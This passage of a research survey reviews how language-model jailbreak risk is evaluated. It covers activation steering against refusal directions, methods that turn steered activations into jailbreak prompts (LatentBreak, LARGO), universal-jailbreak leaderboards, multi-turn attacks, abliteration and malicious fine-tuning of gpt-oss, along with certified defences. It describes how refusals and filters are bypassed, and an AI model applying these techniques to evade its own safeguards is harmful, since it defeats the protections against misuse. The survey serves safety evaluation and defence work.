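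The proof builds on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. For two such prompts, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their activations in a model with weights θ. For the usual kinds of transformer, h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, x² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1 or −1. So if the two activations differ for at least one setting of the weights, they almost surely differ when the weights are initialized at random. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this remains true after any finite number of training steps.

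Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering. Let r be the activation before the vector v is added, and r′ the activation that some other prompt produces. The function is now

g(θ, v) = |r′ − (r + v)|².

When v = 0, g reduces to h, which is not zero everywhere, so neither is g. A random vector therefore almost surely misses the other prompt's state. Since there are finitely many prompts, it almost surely misses all of their states.

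Real steering vectors aren't random. Testers usually compute v as the difference between average activations over two sets of prompts, so v depends on the model's weights. The proof also covers this case, provided that the prompts aren't all the same length and that neither set has a position where every prompt has the same token. It also covers an adversary who sets v equal to the difference between two prompts' activations. This forces a match at one token position, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

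This last case shows an advantage of steering over prompting. A tester can add the vector at every token, including each token of the model's answer, while a user cannot control how the model continues after supplying the prompt. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to a brain–computer interface that moves a muscle from outside. They want benchmarks to report a model's weakness to prompts and its weakness to steering as separate figures.

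### Searching for a matching prompt

They also looked for matching prompts in three small models: Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered each model on ten harmful requests by subtracting the refusal direction, and on ten other questions by adding a direction for an "evil" personality.

The first tool was SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. The number of trials is at most the prompt's length in tokens times the vocabulary size, which is feasible for small models. SipIt recovered every prompt from its natural activations, but when given steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

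This search is exhaustive at the first position, because the activation there depends only on the first token. It is much less informative about later positions, since SipIt assumes the matching prompt has the same length as the original. A long role-play prompt might bring the model close to the steered state just before it answers, and SipIt would not find that prompt.

The researchers then made SipIt accept the nearest token at each position even though none matched. This usually recovered the original request, which the model still refused. So no prompt could produce the steered states, and among prompts of the same length, the one that came closest to producing them was generally the plain request.

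The second experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 harmful requests, each followed by a compliant answer, placed before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones. They were closest with no examples. In the other two models, the distance stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that the two attacks work differently inside the model, which seems right. But it also means that a prompt can defeat refusal without bringing the model near the steered state. In a smaller test, the prompt contained the steered model's answer and an instruction to copy it. Llama copied it word for word, yet its activations still didn't match the steered model's. The copy reveals nothing new about the model, because the prompt supplied the answer, but it does show that identical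 text can come from different states.

### The forced-opening test

The most striking evidence for a gap between steering and prompting is a comparison of two attacks on 572 harmful requests. One forces the model's answer to start with a single ordinary word that usually introduces a compliant reply. The other subtracts the refusal direction. The table gives the share of answers that contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

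| Model | No attack | Forced opening | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The forced opening never worked on the model with latent adversarial training, while steering worked on 91% of requests. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model can resist a prompt attack even when it is highly vulnerable to steering.

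However, the 0% comes from one fixed attack, so it is a poor guide to the worst prompt. The prompt attack IHO, described in the previous section, succeeded on every request against a version of Llama 3 8B hardened by the same kind of training. The requests and judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an evaluator who relied on the forced opening would have called this kind of model safe, whereas steering would have given a roughly correct estimate of its vulnerability to prompts.

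The other rows don't support a separation either. Steering did at least as well as the forced opening on six of the seven models and fell 0.3 points short on the seventh, which is roughly what someone who uses white-box results as a cautious estimate would hope to see. However, the scoring relies on refusal phrases, and by this crude measure Qwen "complied" with more than half of the requests without any attack.

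### What the proof leaves open

The theorem shows that no prompt can put the model in exactly the same state as steering does, but an evaluator cares whether a prompt can produce an equally harmful answer. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the steering vector, so it applies even to one a billionth as long as the refusal direction. Adding that vector would put the model in a state that no prompt can reach, yet the model would go on refusing exactly as before. The fact that prompts can't reach a state therefore doesn't show that the state is harmful, or that the model behaves differently in it than a prompted model would.

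Nearby states matter for the same reason. The model's output probabilities change smoothly with its activations, so a prompt that produced a state close enough to a steered one would have nearly the same effect. In the earlier two-number example, the latent attack reached the state (1.3, 1.6), which gave a probability of 0.62. Even if no prompt produces exactly that state, one that produced (1.31, 1.6) would give 0.63. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can come to steered states. They also acknowledge that some jailbreaks may succeed as often as steering without producing similar activations.

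Computers store activations with a limited number of digits, so exact collisions are possible in principle, and the proof also doesn't cover these. The researchers repeated their tests on a version of Llama 3.2 1B that stores its weights in 4 bits and still found no collisions.

The theorem is a reason to expect that W, the harm score of the worst internal change, can exceed V, the harm score of the worst prompt. But the two attacks don't have to pass through the same states for W to be an upper bound on V or a cautious estimate of it. The theorem does refute the stronger claim, made in some papers, that steering success by itself shows that a jailbreak prompt exists.

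### When a vector can stand in for a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which studies steering as a substitute for prompting, expresses the effect of an added instruction as the difference between the model's activations on the same answer with and without that instruction. Every prompt therefore has some internal change that reproduces its effect, as the containment argument requires. That change may differ at every layer and token, however, which makes it far more flexible than a single fixed vector.

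Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out when one vector is sufficient. They considered a single attention head, which gives each token a weight and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' contributions. Adding a token to the prompt adds a term to this average. Steering an existing token changes its weight and contribution, and the right change can have the same effect as adding a token.

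For example, if the last token of a request has weight 1 and contributes 4, and the rest of the request has weight 3 and contributes 0, the head outputs (1 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 4 = 1. If a prompt adds a token with weight 4 that contributes 5, the output becomes (4 + 0 + 20) / 8 = 3. Steering can get the same output without the extra token by giving the last token the combined weight of the two tokens, 5, and their weighted average contribution, 4.8, since (5 × 4.8 + 3 × 0) / 8 is also 3.

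This requires control over the weight separately from the contribution. The exact condition is that some direction z in activation space leaves a token's contribution unchanged but alters its weight:

W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0.

Here h is the activation at the attending position, and the three matrices turn activations into contributions (W_V), queries (W_Q) and keys (W_K), which the head compares with the queries. When such a direction exists, Zhu and Zhu can construct a steering vector that matches the added token exactly.

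The match holds for one head with the rest of the context fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that a vector can match a prompt throughout a model. When the activation at the reading position changes, the same vector matches the prompt exactly only within a limited set of activations. Outside that set, the error is at most proportional to the distance from it. The set tends to shrink with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, the measured error generally grew with the number of tokens, which is consistent with the theory.

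Their result is therefore compatible with the theorem of Mishra and colleagues. Their method builds a vector to imitate a known prompt in one place, whereas an evaluator who has steered a model successfully already has a vector and needs to find a prompt. The result does weaken the idea that steering works only because the tester keeps intervening. Across four models and five tasks, steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole answer. However, the safety task used steering to strengthen refusal, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

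### Using activations to find text

Even if no prompt reproduces a steered state, the state may help an attacker find a prompt that jailbreaks the model. Two methods use steered states this way, and both produce ordinary text that anyone could type.

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) replaces words in a harmful request with near-synonyms. It keeps a replacement if the request's activation moves closer to the average for harmless requests and a second model rates the meaning as unchanged. The search reads the activations but never changes them, so every state it visits can be reached with a prompt. Across 13 models, the reworded versions of 159 HarmBench requests succeeded 6% to 87% of the time, compared with 0% to 43% for the originals.

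The rewordings succeeded on 10.7% of requests for gpt-oss-20b and 23.9% for Mistral 7B with circuit breakers. Both rates are higher than Piras and colleagues achieved on the same benchmark by removing one refusal direction, and far lower than they achieved with their tuned shift past the decision boundary. The gap between the rewordings and the tuned shift could mean that prompts can't reach the harmful states, or that swapping synonyms is a limited way to search for prompts that do.

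The other method starts from a vector that does not correspond to any text. In *LARGO*, Li, Wang and Mao (2025) run an embedding attack, then have the model itself put the resulting vectors into words. If the text fails as a jailbreak, they start another search from its embeddings, for up to 15 rounds. Against three models, the resulting text succeeded on 42% to 86% of requests, more than GCG and two other prompt attacks in every comparison. The main success measure was loose, since it required only that the answer avoid refusal phrases and contain keywords from the request.

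LARGO more directly challenges the view that white-box success carries no information about weakness to prompts. Mishra and colleagues had also tried turning free vectors into text, by rounding each to the nearest real token, but their printed example is a string of odd words that the model refused. LARGO instead asks the model to describe the vectors, which worked much more often. Rounding looks for text with almost the same embeddings, whereas a description only has to preserve whatever made the vectors effective. These results still don't justify treating a steering success rate as a jailbreak rate, since the search failed on many requests for each model.

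### The model and the product around it

A more practical reason for caution about white-box results doesn't depend on geometry. White-box tests normally examine the bare model, but people who use a closed model reach it through the developer's system. The developer may screen the request before it reaches the model, monitor the model's reasoning or activations while it works, and check the answer before releasing it.

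If the extra layers can only block answers, then for any prompt p

harm score of p on the deployed system ≤ harm score of p on the bare model.

The worst case for the system therefore can't exceed the worst case for the bare model. A true upper bound for the bare model would remain valid for the product, and a low one would be very good news. A high one would be far less informative, because the filters might stop every prompt that gets past the model's own refusal. (The inequality can fail if the product adds abilities as well as filters, for example by letting the model search the web.)

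The size of the difference is hard to measure from outside, since a tester who gets a refusal often can't tell which layer produced it. But tests of whole systems show that products differ greatly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four companies' flagship models, carried out in July 2026 for the non-profit FAR.AI. The team assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together 500 more.

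The requests covered five areas of harm (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 requests in each. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the researchers tried each combination on 8 requests per area first, then on 24, and ran the full set only for combinations that worked on at least half of the requests both times.

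| System | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues credit the two stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences. If a white-box test made all four bare models comply with nearly every request, as such tests have done with most open models, the four products would score about the same. That would be a serious failure for a buyer or regulator who wants to know which product is easier to misuse through text. This comparison is hypothetical because white-box scores for these models are not public.

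### Why finding no jailbreak is not a bound

The two zeros still come from a search, which can miss jailbreaks that exist. When 1,000 random draws contain no success, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the true share of successes is below about 3 in 1,000. If the draws were representative, that bound allows up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the 100 million possible combinations. The $14,200 figure comes from the same kind of calculation. It estimates the minimum an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by this random method, if one exists. A better method could cost less.

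On the other two systems, the results depended heavily on how the attacks were assembled. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the expert assembled from the same techniques. For Grok 4.5 the shares were 6.3% and 77%. None of the expert attacks was a universal jailbreak on the two stronger systems either, which is better evidence of robustness than the random draws alone. But one person built all 500 expert attacks and did not tailor them to any model.

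The automatic judge may also have undercounted successes. Human labellers checked 600 answers and found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall below the 75% threshold. The labellers found no real jailbreaks in the answers from Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the judge's miss rate for those models is unknown. An attack that worked on half of the requests in an area would not have counted as a success on any system, although it would matter a great deal to someone with one of those requests.

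The largest omission was attacks that adapt to the target's replies or internals, such as GCG. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but note that they can be especially effective against the most robust systems. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accordingly describes the result for the two stronger systems as "not a certificate of safety".

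Tests with adaptive attackers suggest that the omission matters. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study in which the technology company Cisco tested 15 closed models. Anthropic's models failed on a low single-digit percentage of single prompts, but on 11% to 16% of attacks that developed over a conversation. The failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25%. Amazon's three models failed less often in conversations than on single prompts, so single-prompt results did not rank the models reliably. Cisco tested mostly older models and used different requests, so its figures can't be applied to FAR.AI's four systems.

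In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that testers eventually broke every system they tried. Over six months, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. A tester who stopped after six hours would have recorded no success against a system that took seven hours to break.

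## The view that white-box tests predict and rank but do not bound

A white-box score can be useful even if it is neither a jailbreak rate nor a ceiling on one. A developer with two versions of a model may only need to know which is easier to jailbreak. On this statistical view, a score is useful to the extent that it predicts the results of resource-intensive prompt attacks. Che and colleagues applied this standard in their regressions, and Beyer and colleagues designed their whole study around it.

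### Three cheap tests and six expensive attacks

Beyer and colleagues attacked 33 open models with 300 harmful requests from AdvBench. For each request, they used 250 candidate prompts from GCG, 200 from AmpleGCG (a model trained to write similar suffixes), 112 from handwritten jailbreaks, 100 from a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, 40 from BEAST and 25 from PAIR. That makes 727 prompts per request for each model, and more than 7 million in all. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judges both flagged it.

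The researchers then tried to forecast each model's share of broken requests from three proxies that take little compute: the embedding attack, a prefilled reply that starts the model's answer with an affirmative phrase, and the plain request with no attack. Only the embedding attack needs white-box access.

They judged the forecasts by linear and rank correlation. Linear (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the models fall on a straight line when one score is plotted against the other. Rank correlation depends only on the models' order on each score. Spearman's version is the linear correlation between the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of model pairs whose order is the same on both scores, minus the share whose order is reversed.

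Suppose plain requests succeed on four models 1%, 2%, 3% and 30% of the time, and resource-intensive attacks succeed 20%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the time. The models rank in the same order on both, so both rank correlations are 1. The linear correlation is only 0.65, and a straight line fitted to these points would predict the attack success rates poorly.

The real plain requests behaved much like this. They generally succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the six attacks broke almost completely. Yet across six model families, they had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the attack results and a Kendall correlation of 0.83. Ignoring ties, the Kendall figure means they ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. The other two proxies had Spearman correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. Both gave better linear fits than plain requests, with the embedding attack reaching 0.87.

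Which method ranked the models best also depended on the number of requests. The embedding attack did best with fewer than 50, and plain requests did best with more. Plain requests need a larger sample because robust models rarely answer them. If a model answers plain requests 1% of the time, a test with 20 requests has an 82% chance of recording no successes, so several quite different models may tie at zero. With 300 requests, the chance of recording no successes falls to 5%.

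### What access to the internals adds

Plain requests were the best test for ranking models. They also took the least computing time, about a fifth of what the embedding attack takes, and they need no access to the models' internals.

White-box access still has advantages. A developer who wants to forecast the success rate itself, not just rank models, benefits from the better linear fit. An evaluator with only a few suitable requests, perhaps in a narrow area of harm, gets a steadier ranking from the embedding attack. Beyer and colleagues expect plain requests to need larger samples as models become more robust, so the embedding attack may become more useful.

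It is uncertain how far these correlations extend to other models and attacks. Of the study's 33 models, 24 are published and the other nine are checkpoints that the team made by giving Llama 3 8B further safety training, so the models are far from independent. Most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The proxies also predict the success of six particular attacks. A proxy that predicts the success of GCG and PAIR well might be much worse at predicting that of a stronger attack such as IHO. If IHO breaks every model completely, the models are equally vulnerable to it and a proxy cannot rank them.

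### Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of tries

The plain-request test took one answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, so it can miss harmful answers that appear under random sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks to five models and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer.

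| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tie on the first measure but differ by ten points on the second, so even a ranking depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Some of the increase may come from judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63% of requests as broken by mistake. The low figure for Olmo 3 suggests a smaller error rate, at least on that model's answers.

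Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and Angell and colleagues use steering to avoid it. They apply importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution in which it is common. They steer the model with the refusal direction so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the steering:

estimated probability = average of h(y) × p(y) / q(y).

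Here y is an answer from the steered model, and h(y) is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of that answer is p(y) under the original model and q(y) under the steered one. Suppose half of the steered answers are harmful, and p(y)/q(y) is 0.0002 for each of them. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000.

The correction needs p and q to be reasonably close, so the researchers mix the two models' predictions and switch back to the original model partway through the answer. On most requests, 1,000 steered samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

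Mishra and colleagues' objection that no prompt can put a model in a steered state largely does not apply to this use of steering, because the steered model only proposes text and the unmodified model determines how much each proposal counts. However, the resulting estimate is for one fixed prompt and does not directly apply to others.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare token when prompts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.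 Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce the target token even once.

Two of their methods use importance sampling on the prompts. They use gradients to favour input tokens that raise the target's score, then reweight the results. Like a jailbreak search, these methods have to find prompts that produce the target output.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) estimates how often a model outputs a target token on random prompts. It records the model's last activation on n prompts and rescales these activations so that their components are uncorrelated. It then finds the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target token, and splits each activation into a part along that vector's direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives n² artificial activations, or about 4.3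 billion when n is 65,536. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD, and QLD was more accurate than a simple bell-curve fit to the token scores. Wu and Hilton are still interested in QLD because searching for prompts can be hopeless in principle. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find a prompt that produces a chosen output, but treating the hash as random would still give an estimate of that output's probability.

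The ranking of methods depends partly on how one scores errors. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs only 1.4. An estimate of zero would cost an infinite amount, so they first adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. An evaluator of a real model wouldn't have those.

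In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested the same models and kinds of text without that adjustment. The prompt searches often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate. Their own method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies and slightly changes them, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the estimate, so keeping a tenth in each of six rounds would give one in a million.

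This method was less biased than QLD. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, it did better on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were much worse, QLD did better because its errors were usually overestimates. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether accuracy or caution matters more before choosing a method.

All these tests involve a single output token and models with at most four layers. A harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long and come from a model with dozens of layers.

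### Extrapolating from sampled queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with full-size models and need no access to activations. They sample a modest number of queries, estimate the probability p that each one elicits the harmful behaviour, and convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, they expect the highest scores to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

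Suppose the best of 100 queries works with probability p = 0.0003 and the best of 1,000 with probability 0.018. Then −ln p is about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in queries halves it. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 queries would work with probability 0.14 (−ln p = 2) and the best of 100,000 with probability 0.37 (−ln p = 1).

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too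 low 72% of the time. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and checked for a keyword, and the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

These forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies, which could make a large difference. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to jailbreak the target, one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. They could forecast the worst of many such rewordings from a 30% sample, but the sample and the rewordings being forecast came from the same pool, so the result does not extend to new kinds of jailbreak.

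An evaluator also cannot solve this by choosing a distribution that includes every prompt. If only one of the 10^100 strings in the earlier 20-token example jailbreaks the model, a random draw finds it with probability 10^−100, far below the 10^−9 at which the tests by Wu and Hilton stopped.

### The Safety-Net measure

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) introduces a prompt attack called LIAR, which has a small language model write many suffixes for a request and tries them all. The paper also proposes Safety-Net, a theoretical measure of vulnerability that compares two models. The first maximises a reward for harmful answers without restriction. The second is trained on the same reward, but starts from the safety-trained model and is penalised for moving far from it. Safety-Net is the first model's average harmful reward minus the second's.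 A large gap means that the original safety training still limits the harm.

Nobody can compute this gap directly, so the researchers prove a limit on it:

Safety-Net ≤ max(R_unsafe − R_safe) − min(R_unsafe − R_safe),

where the maximum and minimum run over possible answers, and the two R terms are the rewards for harmful and safe behaviour. To estimate the right-hand side, they write ten suffixes for each request with LIAR. They measure how surprising the model finds the word "Sure" after each one and take the difference between the most and least surprising cases.

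Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to jailbreak. Llama 2 7B had a high estimate and resisted attacks, while Falcon 7B had a low one and was easy to jailbreak. Pythia 7B was an exception because it had a fairly high estimate but was among the more vulnerable models. Beetham and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that results varied between runs.

The inequality sets an upper bound on the safety margin, but a guarantee of safety would need a lower bound. The margin could be zero even when the upper bound is high. Ten suffixes also can't establish a true maximum or minimum. Safety-Net is therefore another predictor, with less evidence behind it than the proxies that Beyer and colleagues tested.

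### Certificates for small edits

An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that covers every prompt in a stated set. Most certificates for language models cover small edits to one known prompt, and they apply to a defended system instead of the bare model.

SmoothLLM, an early example, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives SmoothLLM's guarantee by assuming that the copies succeed or fail independently. If each of five copies has a 0.8 probability of failing to jailbreak the model, the defence holds with probability 0.94, the chance that at least three copies fail.

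It is hard to know whether 0.8 applies to an attack nobody has seen. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success of GCG and PAIR prompts declines gradually as more characters change. It makes the weaker assumption that the attack still works with some small probability, and estimates the decline from data. Both guarantees cover only attacks that are as fragile as assumed.

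Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid assumptions about fragility by hiding tokens. Their system shows the model many random selections of k of the prompt's n tokens and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If an attacker has replaced r tokens, a selection misses all of them with probability

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k),

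where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Only the other selections can change their vote, so refusal is certain to keep its majority if its original share of the vote exceeds 1.5 − ρ. No share can exceed 1, so ρ must be more than one half.

This explains why certified sets are small. If the system shows 5 tokens of a 20-token request, ρ is 0.75 for one replaced token, 0.55 for two and 0.40 for three. It can certify at most two replacements, and only if at least 95% of the original selections led to refusal. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the certified set contains about two trillion of the 10^100 possible 20-token prompts. A role-play jailbreak that adds hundreds of tokens is far outside the set.

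Showing the model fewer tokens would allow more replacements but reduce its accuracy. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.3% with 90% of the tokens visible to 34.2% with 10%. The paper reports much larger certified sets than this reasoning allows, but those figures are unreliable because its theorem requires a smaller voting margin than its proof supports. At the paper's recommended setting, which shows 70% of the tokens, ρ is 0.3 for one replacement, and the proof certifies nothing.

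Certificates can also cover changes to embeddings, which would complete the containment argument for a limited set of vectors. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) provides such certificates for a simple linear classifier that reads comments token by token and flags toxic ones. The method computes the exact range of scores the classifier could give if every number in every embedding changed by up to a small amount. If the whole range falls on the correct side of the threshold, no such change can alter the verdict.

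But errors can accumulate from token to token. If each token adds 0.01 to the uncertainty and the classifier multiplies the existing uncertainty by 0.9 at each step, the total never exceeds 0.1. If it multiplies by 1.1, the total passes 11 after 50 tokens and the range is too wide to be useful. Training the classifier to shrink its uncertainty raised the certified share of comments from 41% to 59%. The proof applies only to this toy classifier and does not bound what a language model might write.

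### A certificate for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do obtain a bound over all prompts, by restricting the answers. Their system, VALID, is for products with a narrow subject, such as a medical question service. It pairs a general model L with a small guide model G, trained only on text about that subject. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x. The system returns it only if

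L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where N is the answer's length in tokens and k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. Whatever the prompt, then,

probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because the guide does not take it as input. For example, if the guide gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 1%, G(y) is 10^−40. With k = 2 and T = 1, no prompt can make the system return that exact answer with probability above about 10^−28.

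In three tests, 95% of off-topic answers had bounds below 10^−10 when the system was set to reject 10% of legitimate answers. Stricter guarantees lowered the medical system's score on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 on every off-topic answer in the test set, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10.

Each bound applies to one exact wording, and a harmful answer can be worded in a vast number of ways. If 10^12 wordings each had a probability bound of 10^−10, the bounds would add up to 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds over all unwanted answers. Their guide model also measures only whether text resembles its subject, and often can't distinguish a correct statement from its opposite, so dangerous medical advice could pass. A general-purpose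 assistant is even harder to certify this way, because a guide trained on everything users may legitimately ask about would also assign high probability to many harmful answers.

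## The view that refusal should be assumed lost and the remaining capability measured

Forecasting how often refusals will fail is useful only if some of them hold. Wallace and colleagues assume that a determined attacker will get past them all, and ask how much harm the model could then help cause. On this view, evaluators should remove the refusals and measure what the model can do.

Suppose that a prompt makes a model comply with probability c, and that its answers have an average harm score of k when it does. The expected score is c × k. Jailbreak research looks for prompts that raise c, but c can't exceed 1. So if K is the highest value of k that anybody could get out of the model,

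c × k ≤ K.

A model with a low K would be fairly safe even if its safety training failed completely.

Nobody knows K, however, so testers remove refusals, give the model tools, train it further and record the best score it reaches. That score is a lower bound on K, just as the best result of a prompt search is a lower bound on V. The approach searches for the best performance instead of the worst prompt, and it can mislead if the tester searches badly.

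### Open and closed weights

For an open-weight model, a real attacker can copy the tester's attack. The attacker doesn't need a prompt, so it doesn't matter whether one could put the model in the same state. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and free software can abliterate a model in minutes.

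CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism gave Llama 3.1 8B a score of 97 out of 100 for refusing requests about terrorism, and an abliterated copy about 3. The test measures whether a model provides what the user wanted, not whether anyone could act on it, so it shows that c is close to 1 for the abliterated model but gives little information about K.

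Users of a closed model can't edit its weights, so assuming that its refusals are lost means assuming that users find a jailbreak for every request. Each jailbreak must also get past any filters, such as those that helped two of the four products on FAR.AI's leaderboard withstand every attack. If the model is incapable of serious harm even under this deliberately pessimistic assumption, the developer doesn't have to prove that the safeguards work. Otherwise, the result shows only that safety depends on those safeguards.

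### OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training favours attempts that earn a reward.

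The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, did not drop. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors that another model had inserted.

The released version was the wrong one to measure, as one biology test shows. It scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After the training, the model beat the human expert baseline of about 20% on these questions, but it still fell well short of experts at finding errors in protocols.

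The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often by a small margin. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

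For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. The training barely helped, as scores on professional-level challenges stayed within the original model's margin of error and every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

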